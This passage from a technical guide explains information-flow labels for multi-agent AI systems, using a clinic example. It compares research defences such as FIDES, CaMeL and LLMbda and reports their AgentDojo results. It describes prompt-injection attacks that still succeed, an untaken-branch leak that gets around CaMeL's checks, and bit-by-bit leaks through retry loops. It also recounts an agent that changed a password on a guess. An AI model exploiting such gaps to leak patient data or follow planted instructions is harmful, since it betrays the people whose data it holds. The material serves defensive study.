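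4. If the model has requested a tool call, ordinary code compares the label with that tool's policy, and runs the call only if it passes.
5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Any stored data that the tool changed gets the same label. The result enters the context and the loop repeats.

The model never handles the labels, so a planted instruction cannot make it change one. Step 5 also stops a tool from removing a label by accident. If the scheduler copies Ruiz's phone number into a calendar entry, the entry inherits the number's restrictions.

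Suppose the clinic's orchestrator runs this loop with the reader sets from the clinic's table. It receives a request to book a follow-up for Ruiz, then looks up her details one at a time.

| What the orchestrator reads | Label on its context afterwards | Subagents it may write to |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with Ruiz's name | {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent, letter writer} | All three |
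| The times she is free | {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent} | Scheduler, billing agent |
| Her phone number | {orchestrator, scheduler} | Scheduler |
| Her diagnosis | {orchestrator} | None |

Once the orchestrator has read the diagnosis, it may no longer write to the scheduler. The check would block even "Book a 30-minute visit on Tuesday", because the software can't determine whether the diagnosis influenced that sentence.

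### Label creep

This accumulation of restrictions is called label creep. Reading the diagnosis last would let the orchestrator write to the scheduler first, but no reading order solves the whole problem. Reading the phone number bars the orchestrator from writing to the billing agent, and reading the insurance number bars it from writing to the scheduler. Once it has read both, it can write to neither, even if it never sees the diagnosis.

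The subagents add restrictions of their own. The scheduler has read the phone number and the free times, so its reply carries the label {orchestrator, scheduler}. The orchestrator may read "Thursday at 3:30 p.m." but may not pass it to the billing agent, which needs the date for the insurer.

Once a message is blocked, nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock it, because joining labels never adds a reader. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for a system with labels like the clinic's. The message can go out only through a step outside the model, such as an approval or a trusted program that removes the sensitive part. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that conservative tracking can make agents unusable if there are no safe rules for relaxing labels.

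A team's layout affects how fast labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks without language models. Each task was a random network of tool calls (usually 20), some of which returned sensitive data. An agent that received or relayed sensitive data kept the sensitive label permanently. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

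They compared each layout with an ideal one in which agents that need each other's results talk directly. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls under the label was about 5 percentage points higher in the star layout than in the ideal one, about 4 points higher in the hierarchy, and about 3 points higher in a ring. A team in which every agent could message every other matched the ideal. The star did worst because all its traffic passes through an orchestrator that collects every label.

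This conflicts with the advice on preventing leaks. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's LangGraph tests, the star exposed facts to added agents less often than the peer-to-peer teams did. Gregory and colleagues' simulated agents pass on only what the task requires, so connecting them all causes no over-sharing. Real agents share too much, so a clinic would be unwise to let them all talk to one another just to slow label creep.

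Their other suggestion, giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of spreading them at random, suits the clinic better. It reduced the share of affected calls at every team size. The clinic could let only the letter writer open medical notes. But even the ideal layout left many calls under the sensitive label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the problem.

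### How FIDES hides results

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, slows label creep by keeping some results out of the planner's context. It hides a result only when showing it would make the context's label stricter, whereas Willison's pattern hides every result behind a variable name.

At the clinic, the orchestrator's context starts with a label that all four agents satisfy. When the database returns Ruiz's record, FIDES compares the label on each field with the label on the context. The name is safe to show. The other four fields have stricter labels, so FIDES stores each one in memory with its label and shows the planner this:

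> name: Ana Ruiz
> phone: #record_0.phone
> free times: #record_0.times
> insurance number: #record_0.insurance
> diagnosis: #record_0.diagnosis

The context's label has not changed, so the orchestrator may still write to anyone. It asks for a message to the scheduler that contains the name, #record_0.phone and #record_0.times. FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents and checks each argument's label. The scheduler may read all three, so the message goes out. If the orchestrator had added #record_0.diagnosis, the check would have failed.

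This works only if the database labels each field separately. If it put a single label on the whole record, that label would be {orchestrator}, and FIDES would hide the record in one variable that no subagent could receive.

When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to its context and tightens the context's label. It can also send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer is stored in a new variable with the joined label of everything involved. FIDES can restrict that answer to a type with few possible values, such as yes or no, which a policy may treat more leniently.

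Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check before a tool call:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences may run only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers.** A call may send data through a channel only if the data's reader set allows it.

A developer can adjust the first policy for each argument. For example, a messaging tool might require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted but accept an untrusted message body, so that an agent can forward web search results.

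Costa and colleagues point out that if a system enforces only the trusted-action policy, data can reach an unauthorized reader only through a decision made in a trusted context. They suggest one can assume such a disclosure is intentional. That assumption is reasonable when the concern is an outside attacker, but not when it is over-sharing, because a trusted orchestrator can disclose a diagnosis that nobody at the clinic meant to share.

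### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. They compared it with a basic planner that runs the loop described above and hides nothing. The figures below are for GPT-4o, with completion rates averaged over the four task groups.

| Planner | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
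|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 0 |

With the policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. FIDES therefore completes some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block, though with GPT-4o it still completes far fewer than an unprotected agent. Hiding data also confuses weaker models. With the policies off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 points lower than the basic planner's when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. The gap would probably be smaller with newer models.

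The basic planner completed 73% of travel tasks, compared with 41% for FIDES. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the policies rarely blocked the basic planner, while GPT-4o had difficulty using FIDES's variables correctly.

The zeros in the last column depend on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A clinic would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach. AgentDojo's own scoring also recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected the cases where they disagreed with the scoring and found blocked calls that had been counted as successes, actions that the policy allowed, and text changes that did not affect the plan.

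In these tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, so the agent could read trusted data even when it was confidential. The researchers relied on the policies to prevent improper disclosure. This is the main limitation for a clinic trying to keep a diagnosis from its scheduler. The mechanism is the same for both kinds of label, but the completion rates were measured with an agent that was free to read secrets.

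Hiding data can also lead the planner to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the planner decided from the amounts that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

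### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the stored data that agree on everything public, and differ only in the secrets. Let g stand for the effect of the particular actions that the agent took when it started from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that:

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

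In other words, if someone replayed the same actions with a different secret, an observer who sees only public data would notice no difference. The definition covers the content of messages but not the choice of actions, because it holds the actions fixed.

The clinic's rule on expensive drugs is an example of this gap. Suppose the orchestrator inspects Ruiz's diagnosis, sees hepatitis C, and calls a tool that requests advance approval from the billing agent. The only argument is #record_0.insurance, which the billing agent may read, so the permitted-readers check passes. Replaying the call for a patient with asthma would send the same kind of request, so explicit secrecy holds. But the orchestrator would never have made the call for a patient with asthma, so the billing agent can still work out the diagnosis. The proof also leaves out what an observer could learn from the timing of a call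 or the size of a network message.

Noninterference would close the gap. It guarantees that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorized observer can see, including which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive for this kind of agent. They argue that once an agent had called any tool that may read protected data, enforcing noninterference would essentially forbid it from calling a tool that may write somewhere less protected. The clinic's orchestrator, for example, could not write to anyone after looking up Ruiz's record. TaintDroid, which tracked private data on Android phones, and web browsers also settled for less than noninterference.

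An agent that plans everything in advance can track labels somewhat better. In SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through it. When the plan branches on a condition, the checker adds the condition's label to every step in both branches. If a plan requested approval only "if the diagnosis is hepatitis C", the checker would add the diagnosis's label to the request, and SPA would reject the plan because the billing agent may not read the diagnosis. FIDES has no such branch to check because its planner decides each step as it goes.

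### Re-running the model without the secret

Label creep comes from assuming that everything in the context influenced the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, instead look for a smaller set of inputs that would have been enough:

1. The model writes a draft from the full context.
2. The system picks a less restrictive label and removes every document that the label does not cover.
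3. It measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same draft from what remains.
4. If the difference is small, the system keeps that label and tries to relax it further.
5. The model runs again on the reduced context, and the system returns the new answer with the new label. It discards the draft.

For a prompt x, a draft y and a full context C, the test in steps 3 and 4 is

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

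where C′ is the reduced context, λ is a tolerance that the developer sets, and U scores how well the model predicts the draft.

If the orchestrator's draft to the scheduler did not depend on the diagnosis, removing the diagnosis would barely change the score. The orchestrator would then write the message again without it and could send the new version to the scheduler. If the draft mentioned hepatitis C, removing the diagnosis would lower the score sharply, and the draft would keep its strict label.

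Step 5 makes the method safe because the final answer comes from a model run that never included the removed documents. The test in step 3 is only a heuristic, and a planted instruction might cause it to give the wrong result, but a mistake there makes the answer worse without disclosing the removed documents' contents. This guarantee holds only if the remaining documents are labeled correctly.

The method gives up some protection against implicit flow, because the system consults the full context when it chooses the label. If the clinic's scheduler received messages about most patients but not about those whose diagnosis had affected the draft, it could learn something about those patients from the missing messages. Siddiqui and colleagues guarantee only that the returned text does not depend on forbidden documents.

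The researchers tested the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the system had to find every smallest set of documents that could answer the question. It found exactly the right sets for 85.9% of the questions. When the researchers instead asked the model which documents had influenced its answer, the smaller model was right 1.6% of the time and the larger one 12.7%. A developer should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of what it used.

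Real prose was harder. On questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not, the smaller model found a better label in 57% of the cases where one existed. In 23% of its improvements, it had dropped an article that the correct answer needed. The tolerance was also hard to set, since accuracy fell considerably when it was too high or too low.

The search can be slow, because in the worst case the number of model runs grows exponentially with the number of documents. But the number of runs never exceeds the number of possible labels, and the clinic's table produces only six. The clinic could also skip the search, because it knows who will receive each message. It could remove everything the recipient isn't allowed to read and have the orchestrator write the message from the rest. That would take one extra run per message, and the decision about what to remove would no longer depend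 on the draft.

### Graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from May, suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with ones that measure how much information an output carries about each input. A message that barely depended on the diagnosis would get a low score and might be allowed out. The paper presents this as a research direction and does not implement it.

*GIF* (2026) develops a version of the idea. It takes the numbers that the model uses internally to represent a span of input, such as the sentence with Ruiz's diagnosis, and measures how much small changes to them shift the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. If the probabilities barely change, little information has flowed from the span to the output. A policy can then set a limit above which the system blocks the message or asks for permission. According to *Information Flow Control* (2026),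 a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab, the aim is to avoid the "taint explosion" that coarse labels cause when any word of input can influence any word of output.

Graded labels give weaker protection than re-running does, because the model that writes the final message has still read the secret. *GIF* describes its guarantee as "locally sound" and measures the effect of small changes around the actual input. The clinic needs to know what happens when "hepatitis C" is replaced with "asthma", which is a different test from making a small change to "hepatitis C".

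A limit on the amount of information also protects some secrets poorly. Whether Ruiz has hepatitis C is a single bit, so a message could reveal it completely while carrying very little information. Small amounts can also add up over many messages, so the clinic would need a limit for the whole task as well as for each message. Graded labels could help the clinic decide which messages a person should review, but a clinic that needs a firm guarantee should use a method that removes the diagnosis first.

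### Reading the secret in a separate branch

APPA keeps ordinary strict labels, but when the main agent needs to examine restricted data, it starts a disposable copy of itself to do the reading. The copy takes on the stricter label and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as one item from a closed list. The system then discards the copy, and the main agent continues with its old context and label.

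In 6,600 test runs on two sets of tasks, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs where it was used as a defense. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a subverted copy can still return a false answer from the list, and they do not claim noninterference. The fixed format limits how much information the copy can return, but the choice from the list can itself be the secret.

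The copy starts with everything in the main agent's context, as a fork does. At the clinic, this would be harmless only if the orchestrator's context contained nothing the copy shouldn't see.

APPA also corrects a weakness in checks that look only at what an agent has read so far. The paper gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it in one step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so an ordinary check would pass, and the system would discover the problem only after sending the e-mail. APPA works out the label the call would produce and checks it before the call runs. When the result arrives, APPA checks again in case the tool returned something more sensitive than its developer had declared.

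### Attaching and checking labels between agents

Costa and colleagues tested single agents. In a team, each message also has to include its label, and somebody has to decide who attaches the label and who checks it.

The label should come from the software that runs the agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and requires the labels, and the code that passes them on and enforces them, to work correctly. If the system accepted the orchestrator's statement that "this message is public", a planted instruction could make the orchestrator write it.

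At the start of the process, some person or program has to label the original data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers each sensitive record before the agents begin. The entry contains the record's text, its category, the person it concerns and everyone who may receive it. That person can fill in the entry, or software can derive it from existing access lists. The clinic could generate its entries from its table. (The paper also claims that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which is wrong. FIDES's planning loop checks the policy in ordinary code.)

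Unlabelled data needs a default label. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest the strictest one, which is safe but causes label creep immediately. APPA marks the data as unknown and lets the agent keep working with it. When a check requires the label, the system calls an approved program to determine it, and blocks the action if the program can't. Deferring the labelling this way would suit a clinic that adds new tools faster than it can label them.

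Once the data has labels, the software can copy them from agent to agent. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system designed for teams, does this whenever one agent sends a message to another or retrieves stored information. A model may point to evidence about where something came from, but only a written rule at the sink can remove a label.

The sender's software can check a delegation message like any other tool call, but it is just as important that the receiver's software keep the message's labels. In Costa and colleagues' loop, an agent's first instructions count as trusted and public by default, and a subagent's first instructions are the orchestrator's message. If the clinic ran FIDES separately in each agent and kept that default, Ruiz's phone number would leave the orchestrator with a reader set of two and arrive at the scheduler as public. The scheduler could then copy it into a note for every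 agent, and its own checks would allow it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same fault with trust labels when they ran CaMeL separately in each agent. Their remedy, passing values as variables with the tags still attached, should also work for reader sets. The scheduler's software would have to give the scheduler's context the message's label at the start, then label the reply according to what the scheduler had read. These steps follow from the method, but the FIDES experiments did not test them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES detected only 5 of 30 flows that crossed between agents or sessions, which suggests that these boundaries are a weak point.

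Labels are also harder to enforce between agents run by different organizations. If the clinic's billing agent sent Ruiz's insurance number to an agent at the insurer, the clinic could attach a label but could not make the insurer's software enforce it. A digital signature would let the insurer verify who attached the label, but not whether the label was correct. The clinic should therefore treat the insurer's agent as a sink and send it only what the insurer as a whole may have.

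### Labels in memory

A label that disappears when a task ends gives little protection to an agent with a memory. SPA therefore saves each result with its label and a description that later planners may read. The description gives the value's format and meaning. If a later request needs the value, the planner refers to it by its description, and the system retrieves the value with its original label while the plan runs.

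The planner writes these descriptions before it sees any result, so it cannot copy a diagnosis from the value into the description, but it could copy one from the user's request. If the receptionist typed "save Ruiz's hepatitis C results", the description might well mention the disease, and every later planner could read it.

To test this memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, in which later requests depended on earlier results. When the earlier result existed, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the label checks off and 89.9% with them on. The memory works well even though the planner sees only descriptions of the stored values. Showing it the values too raised the share of completed tasks only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

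The label checks had a much larger effect, cutting completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. They showed little benefit in this test because the share of successful attacks was already 0.3% without them and fell to 0.2%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used hardly tests whether planted text can stay in memory and cause harm later. They also tested one agent over many requests rather than a team. Agents that share a memory could use the same three-part storage, as long as each retrieval checks which agent is asking.

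Ordinary files need labels too, since agents often leave notes for one another in them. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line program for agents, stores a label for each file and keeps it after the command and the session end. When a later command reads the file, Flowsh adds the file's label to the others. One label covers the whole file, and a command that opens a file without reading it still picks up the label. If the clinic's agents shared a single notes file, the first entry about Ruiz's diagnosis would restrict everything else in it, including notes about other patients. Separate files for each patient and each reader set would prevent this.

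Stored labels can also go out of date. Suppose the clinic switches to plain appointment letters and removes the letter writer from the diagnosis row of its table. The label on a copy of the diagnosis saved last month would still list the letter writer as a permitted reader. The clinic could avoid this by storing a reference to the row and looking up the current readers each time an agent retrieves the value.

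### A shipped product

Developers can already use a version of FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced the release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, each piece of content carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label, the labels pass automatically through tool calls, and the software enforces the policies before a sensitive tool runs.

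The documented confidentiality labels are public, private and user-identity, which are coarser than the reader sets in the research paper. With only those values, the clinic would have to mark both the insurance number and the diagnosis as private, so it could not let the billing agent read one without the other. Microsoft's general guide to information-flow control does mention lists of permitted readers as a possible label, so the clinic should check whether the version it installs supports them.

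It should also test whether labels survive delegation. It could mark an invented diagnosis as private, have the orchestrator pass it to a subagent, and ask the subagent to send it through a public tool. If the call goes through, the label was lost on the way. Repeating the request in a new session would show whether the label also survives in memory.

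## Checking information flow with types and proofs

Software that tracks labels at run time can check only the steps an agent takes. Girrens and Wang's SPA instead checks a complete plan, including every branch, before any tool runs. A type checker can do the same for a program, rejecting it before it runs if it might send a secret to the wrong agent.

### Labels as types

Most programming languages give each value a type, such as text or number, and many have a type checker that rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date. An information-flow type system adds a label to the type. The clinic's developer would declare the labels once, from the clinic's table:

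```
times     : text {orchestrator, scheduler, billing agent}
phone     : text {orchestrator, scheduler}
insurance : text {orchestrator, billing agent}
diagnosis : text {orchestrator, letter writer}
```

The checker works out the rest. Text built from two variables gets the join of their labels, which here is the intersection of their reader sets. The checker also keeps a set P of the agents that may learn that the program has reached the current line. P starts with every agent. Inside an `if`, it shrinks to the members that may also read the condition, which blocks implicit flows.

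The rule for sending a message m to an agent a is:

```
Γ ⊢ m : text R        a ∈ R ∩ P
───────────────────────────────
       Γ, P ⊢ send(a, m)
```

Γ stands for the declarations, and ⊢ means that the checker can derive what is on the right from what is on the left. If the declarations imply that m has the reader set R, the program may send m to an agent only if that agent is in both R and P, the set of agents that may know the program reached this line. Similarly, the program may store m in a variable only if all the variable's readers are in both R and P.

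The checker accepts this program, because the scheduler may read both values:

```
send(scheduler, "Free: " + times + ". Text " + phone)
```

It rejects this one:

```
if diagnosis == "hepatitis C":
    send(billing_agent, "Obtain advance approval for " + insurance)
```

The billing agent may read the insurance number, but inside the `if`, P is {orchestrator, letter writer}, which excludes the billing agent. The checker determines this without access to Ruiz's diagnosis.

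The error message depends only on the program and the declarations, so the model that wrote the program can read the message and try again without learning anything about her. The rule also rejects some programs that reveal nothing, such as one that sends the same request in both branches of the `if`.

### Noninterference

A type system like this is useful only if the programs it accepts don't leak secrets. To show this, researchers usually try to prove a property called noninterference. Suppose the same program runs twice, on two records that differ only in data the billing agent isn't allowed to read. Noninterference requires that the billing agent see exactly the same thing both times.

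Most proofs establish a slightly weaker version, termination-insensitive noninterference, which lets a secret affect whether the program finishes. If a program crashes only for patients with hepatitis C, anyone who notices the crash learns the diagnosis. Preventing such leaks would require proving that no secret can cause a crash or an endless loop, which is much harder.

### The branch that did not run

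CaMeL checks labels while the program runs, and it handles the simple case correctly. If a program tries to send a message inside an `if` that tests a secret, CaMeL blocks the message. Garby and colleagues found a way around this check that uses variables. Their example reveals whether a bank balance is above a threshold. At the clinic, it would look like this:

```
1  other = True
2  hep_c = True
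3  if diagnosis == "hepatitis C": other = False
4  if other: hep_c = False
5  if hep_c: send(billing_agent, "Please check " + insurance)
```

CaMeL restricts a variable when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old label.

| After line | Ruiz, who has hepatitis C | A patient with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `other` is False and restricted | `other` is True and unrestricted |
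| 4 | `hep_c` is True and unrestricted | `hep_c` is False and unrestricted |
| 5 | The message goes out | No message |

For Ruiz, the program skips the assignment in line 4, so `hep_c` keeps the label that lets anyone know it, even though its value now matches the secret. The billing agent can work out the diagnosis from whether the message arrives.

A type checker would reject the program regardless of the patient. Line 3 changes `other` under a condition that only the orchestrator and the letter writer may read, so only those two may read `other`. The same restriction then applies to `hep_c`, so the message in line 5 breaks the rule for sending.

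A planner could write a leak like the one in this example by accident, because programs often set a default value, change it inside an `if` and test it later. Researchers have known about leaks of this kind since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

### One bit at a time

Another leak comes from the software around the tracker. When a CaMeL program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the label tracking calls the planner for a new program and runs it. Whether the policy blocked a program can depend on a secret, so each failure may leak one bit to the planner about data it is not supposed to see.

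Leaking a single bit is often tolerable, and termination-insensitive guarantees allow it, but each new program can test something different. Ruiz's insurance number has five digits, so there are 100,000 possibilities. If every attempt halved the remaining possibilities, seventeen attempts would identify the number. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, but Garby and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee.

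The clinic could limit this leak by tracking labels through the retry loop as well as the program, capping the number of attempts, or letting the planner correct its mistakes on invented patient records and running only the finished program on real ones.

### Three designs for agents that write programs

Three designs from 2026 build on these ideas but differ in how much they check in advance. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which uses the type checker of the programming language Scala 3. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, which uses the language Haskell. Garby and colleagues created a small language called LLMbda.

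| | TACIT | ELBA | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked before the program runs | Whether code that handles a secret could also write a file or send a message | Whether the program uses only the kinds of action its type permits | Only the syntax |
| Checked while it runs | File paths, network addresses and outside commands | Labels for readers and trust, and file paths | Labels on every value and on the conversation |
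| What the developer writes | Typed descriptions of the tools, and a list of what is secret | The application in Haskell, with labels on data and checks on tools | Tools in LLMbda, with labels on data and checks before sensitive actions |

### Code that can read a secret but not send it

In TACIT, a capability is a value in the program that lets the code holding it do something, such as write to a particular file. Scala's types record which capabilities a function may use. A function of type `String -> String` is "pure", meaning it can't use any. It can compute an answer but can't write a file or send a message.

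TACIT hands each secret to the agent's program inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the secret and wraps the result again, but it accepts only pure functions. If `note` is the doctor's note on Ruiz, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

```
note.map(n => n.length)             // accepted
note.map(n => scheduler.send(n))    // rejected
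```

This also stops the implicit flow to the billing agent, because only code inside `map` can test the diagnosis, and that code can't send anything. Odersky and colleagues do not try to prevent leaks through timing, such as a function that runs longer for one diagnosis than another. If the program starts an outside command, the protection depends on which commands are permitted.

The model that writes the program is untrusted. If it prints a wrapped value, it receives the text `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real content on a separate channel. To get a summary of the doctor's note, the program passes the wrapped note to a second, trusted model, whose answer comes back wrapped.

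The clinic would need to extend the wrapper, which marks a value as classified but does not list who may read it. It could define a separate wrapper for each set of readers, and a messaging tool for each subagent that opens only the wrappers whose readers include that subagent. Odersky and colleagues expect their approach to extend to subagents, which would receive some of the parent agent's capabilities, but they leave a full test to future work.

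They tested the basic design on a software project that contained secret keys and documents. For each of two models, they ran 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. No secret reached the agent's output with the wrapper on. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of its 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 11. The wrapper did not reduce the share of legitimate tasks that either model completed.

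Writing typed programs did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tool calls. On coding tasks, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

TACIT's results on AgentDojo were more mixed. Only one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials, because the agent quoted hotel reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. TACIT's completion rates differed widely from CaMeL's published ones on some groups of tasks, although Odersky and colleagues call them comparable. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

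### Subagents that inherit the rules

ELBA's most useful feature for a team is how it handles subagents. A developer starts an agent by calling an ordinary Haskell function, and the type of the expected result limits what the agent may do. ELBA prompts the model for a program, checks the program's type, and runs it if the check passes. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model so that it can try again. When the expected result is a plain number, the agent's program can't read a file or send a message.

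That program can start subagents by calling the same function. The type checker then applies the parent's restrictions to the subagent, and the parent may tighten them but can't loosen them. For example, the clinic's orchestrator could start a letter writer that may only return text, and the letter writer couldn't start a helper with access to the patient database.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as ELBA checks all the generated code first. The guarantee covers secrecy only if the developer supplies a library whose types express the right rule.

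An existing library called LIO enforces secrecy by checking labels while the program runs. The types ensure that an agent can act only through LIO, which allows or blocks each message. LIO keeps one label for the whole computation and tightens it with each read, so label creep returns. To limit this, the program can run a subagent in a separate computation and receive its answer as a sealed, labelled value. The parent can pass this value on unopened without changing its own label.

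On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, four recent models each completed 8 to 10 with ELBA's policies on and 4 to 6 with CaMeL. With ELBA's policies off, they completed 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents keep writing new programs as they read data.

None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against these models even with policies off, so the standard test could not measure what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received a planted instruction, they removed its real task and left only the attacker's text. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies on.

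This is good evidence that the rules hold even when an attacker controls a subagent. But the attacks were planted instructions, and the experiment did not measure whether subagents pass one another facts they don't need.

### Fork, clear and a proof

LLMbda checks labels at run time, as CaMeL does, instead of using a type system. Garby and colleagues proved that these checks enforce noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They wrote the proof in Lean, so a computer checks every step. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and the theorems apply to that interpreter.

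The language treats the conversation with the model as data that has its own label. Sending a value to the model adds the value's restrictions to the conversation, and the model's reply inherits them all. Two operations keep the restrictions from spreading:

- `fork` saves the conversation, runs a piece of the program, then restores the saved conversation and returns only the result.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

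Suppose the clinic's program forks, clears, and asks the model which leaflet fits the doctor's note. Only the orchestrator and the letter writer may read the answer. The main conversation is unchanged, so it keeps its label and the program can still write to the scheduler. Together, forking and clearing serve the same purpose as a quarantined model. Garby and colleagues compare them to Claude Code's subagents.

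LLMbda prevents the untaken-branch leak by stopping a program that tries to change a less restricted conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Stopping can reveal one bit, so the theorem is termination-insensitive.

The theorem also has to allow for chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. The two runs therefore need to produce matching probabilities instead of identical messages. Suppose the billing agent receives the date of a visit, and a program sometimes gets stuck when the patient has hepatitis C:

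| | "Tuesday" | "Thursday" | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Asthma, case A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Asthma, case B | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The theorem permits case A because the hepatitis C row would match the asthma row exactly if the stuck runs had finished, half with each answer. It rules out case B because "Thursday" already occurs 30% of the time with hepatitis C, and finishing more runs can't lower that to 20%.

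Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each visible result under the two diagnoses. By the theorem, there are probabilities ω, summing to at most 1, with μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result. The two rows therefore differ by at most the average of their chances of getting stuck, which is 10 percentage points in case A. If the program always finishes, the rows are identical.

The proof constructs ω from a second, hypothetical interpreter. This interpreter stops running any part of the program as soon as that part's label shows that the billing agent is not allowed to see it, and substitutes a dummy value. It never uses the secret, so it gives the same probabilities for both diagnoses. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

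### The banking tests

To test whether such a strict language is practical, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The agent tests its program on artificial data until it runs without errors, then writes a final version that runs on the real account. The planner therefore never corrects its program using errors that depend on real secrets. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, over three attempts at each task.

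| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The LLMbda agent's results match those of CaMeL without policies within the margin of error, which is about ±20 percentage points because there are so few tasks. Its lead over CaMeL with policies is harder to interpret, because the LLMbda agent had somewhat looser policies and was allowed to mark untrusted data as trusted (endorsement).

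Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Two-thirds of the runs were easy to defend because the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. Both successes were among the other 423 runs, which were a real test of the labels.

### Why a proved system lost twice

Both successes came from the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment tool accepts only trusted recipients, so the agent's program endorsed what it read in the file and then paid the attacker.

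The proof is still correct, because it doesn't cover this case. The theorem guarantees that untrusted data can't influence anything the system treats as trusted, provided nothing is endorsed. Endorsement is a deliberate exception, and here the user had asked the agent to trust the file. No label can show that somebody has swapped one payment request for another.

Garby and colleagues confirmed that the attack fails when they forbid endorsement, but the agent then completes fewer tasks. With MiMo-v2.5, the share of tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

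They also proved that endorsement can't weaken secrecy. A secret can't affect what an unauthorized observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes, no matter what untrusted data an attacker chooses or what the program endorses. This is the more important theorem for a clinic that mainly wants to keep the diagnosis from the scheduler, and the two successful attacks don't contradict it.

The guarantee depends on the clinic labelling its data correctly and putting a check on every tool that sends something out. The theorem treats tools and data sources as part of the program, so it doesn't cover an outside calendar service that keeps copies of what it receives. It also doesn't cover a script that restarts the whole program each time it fails, which would bring back the retry leak.

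### What the checker cannot see

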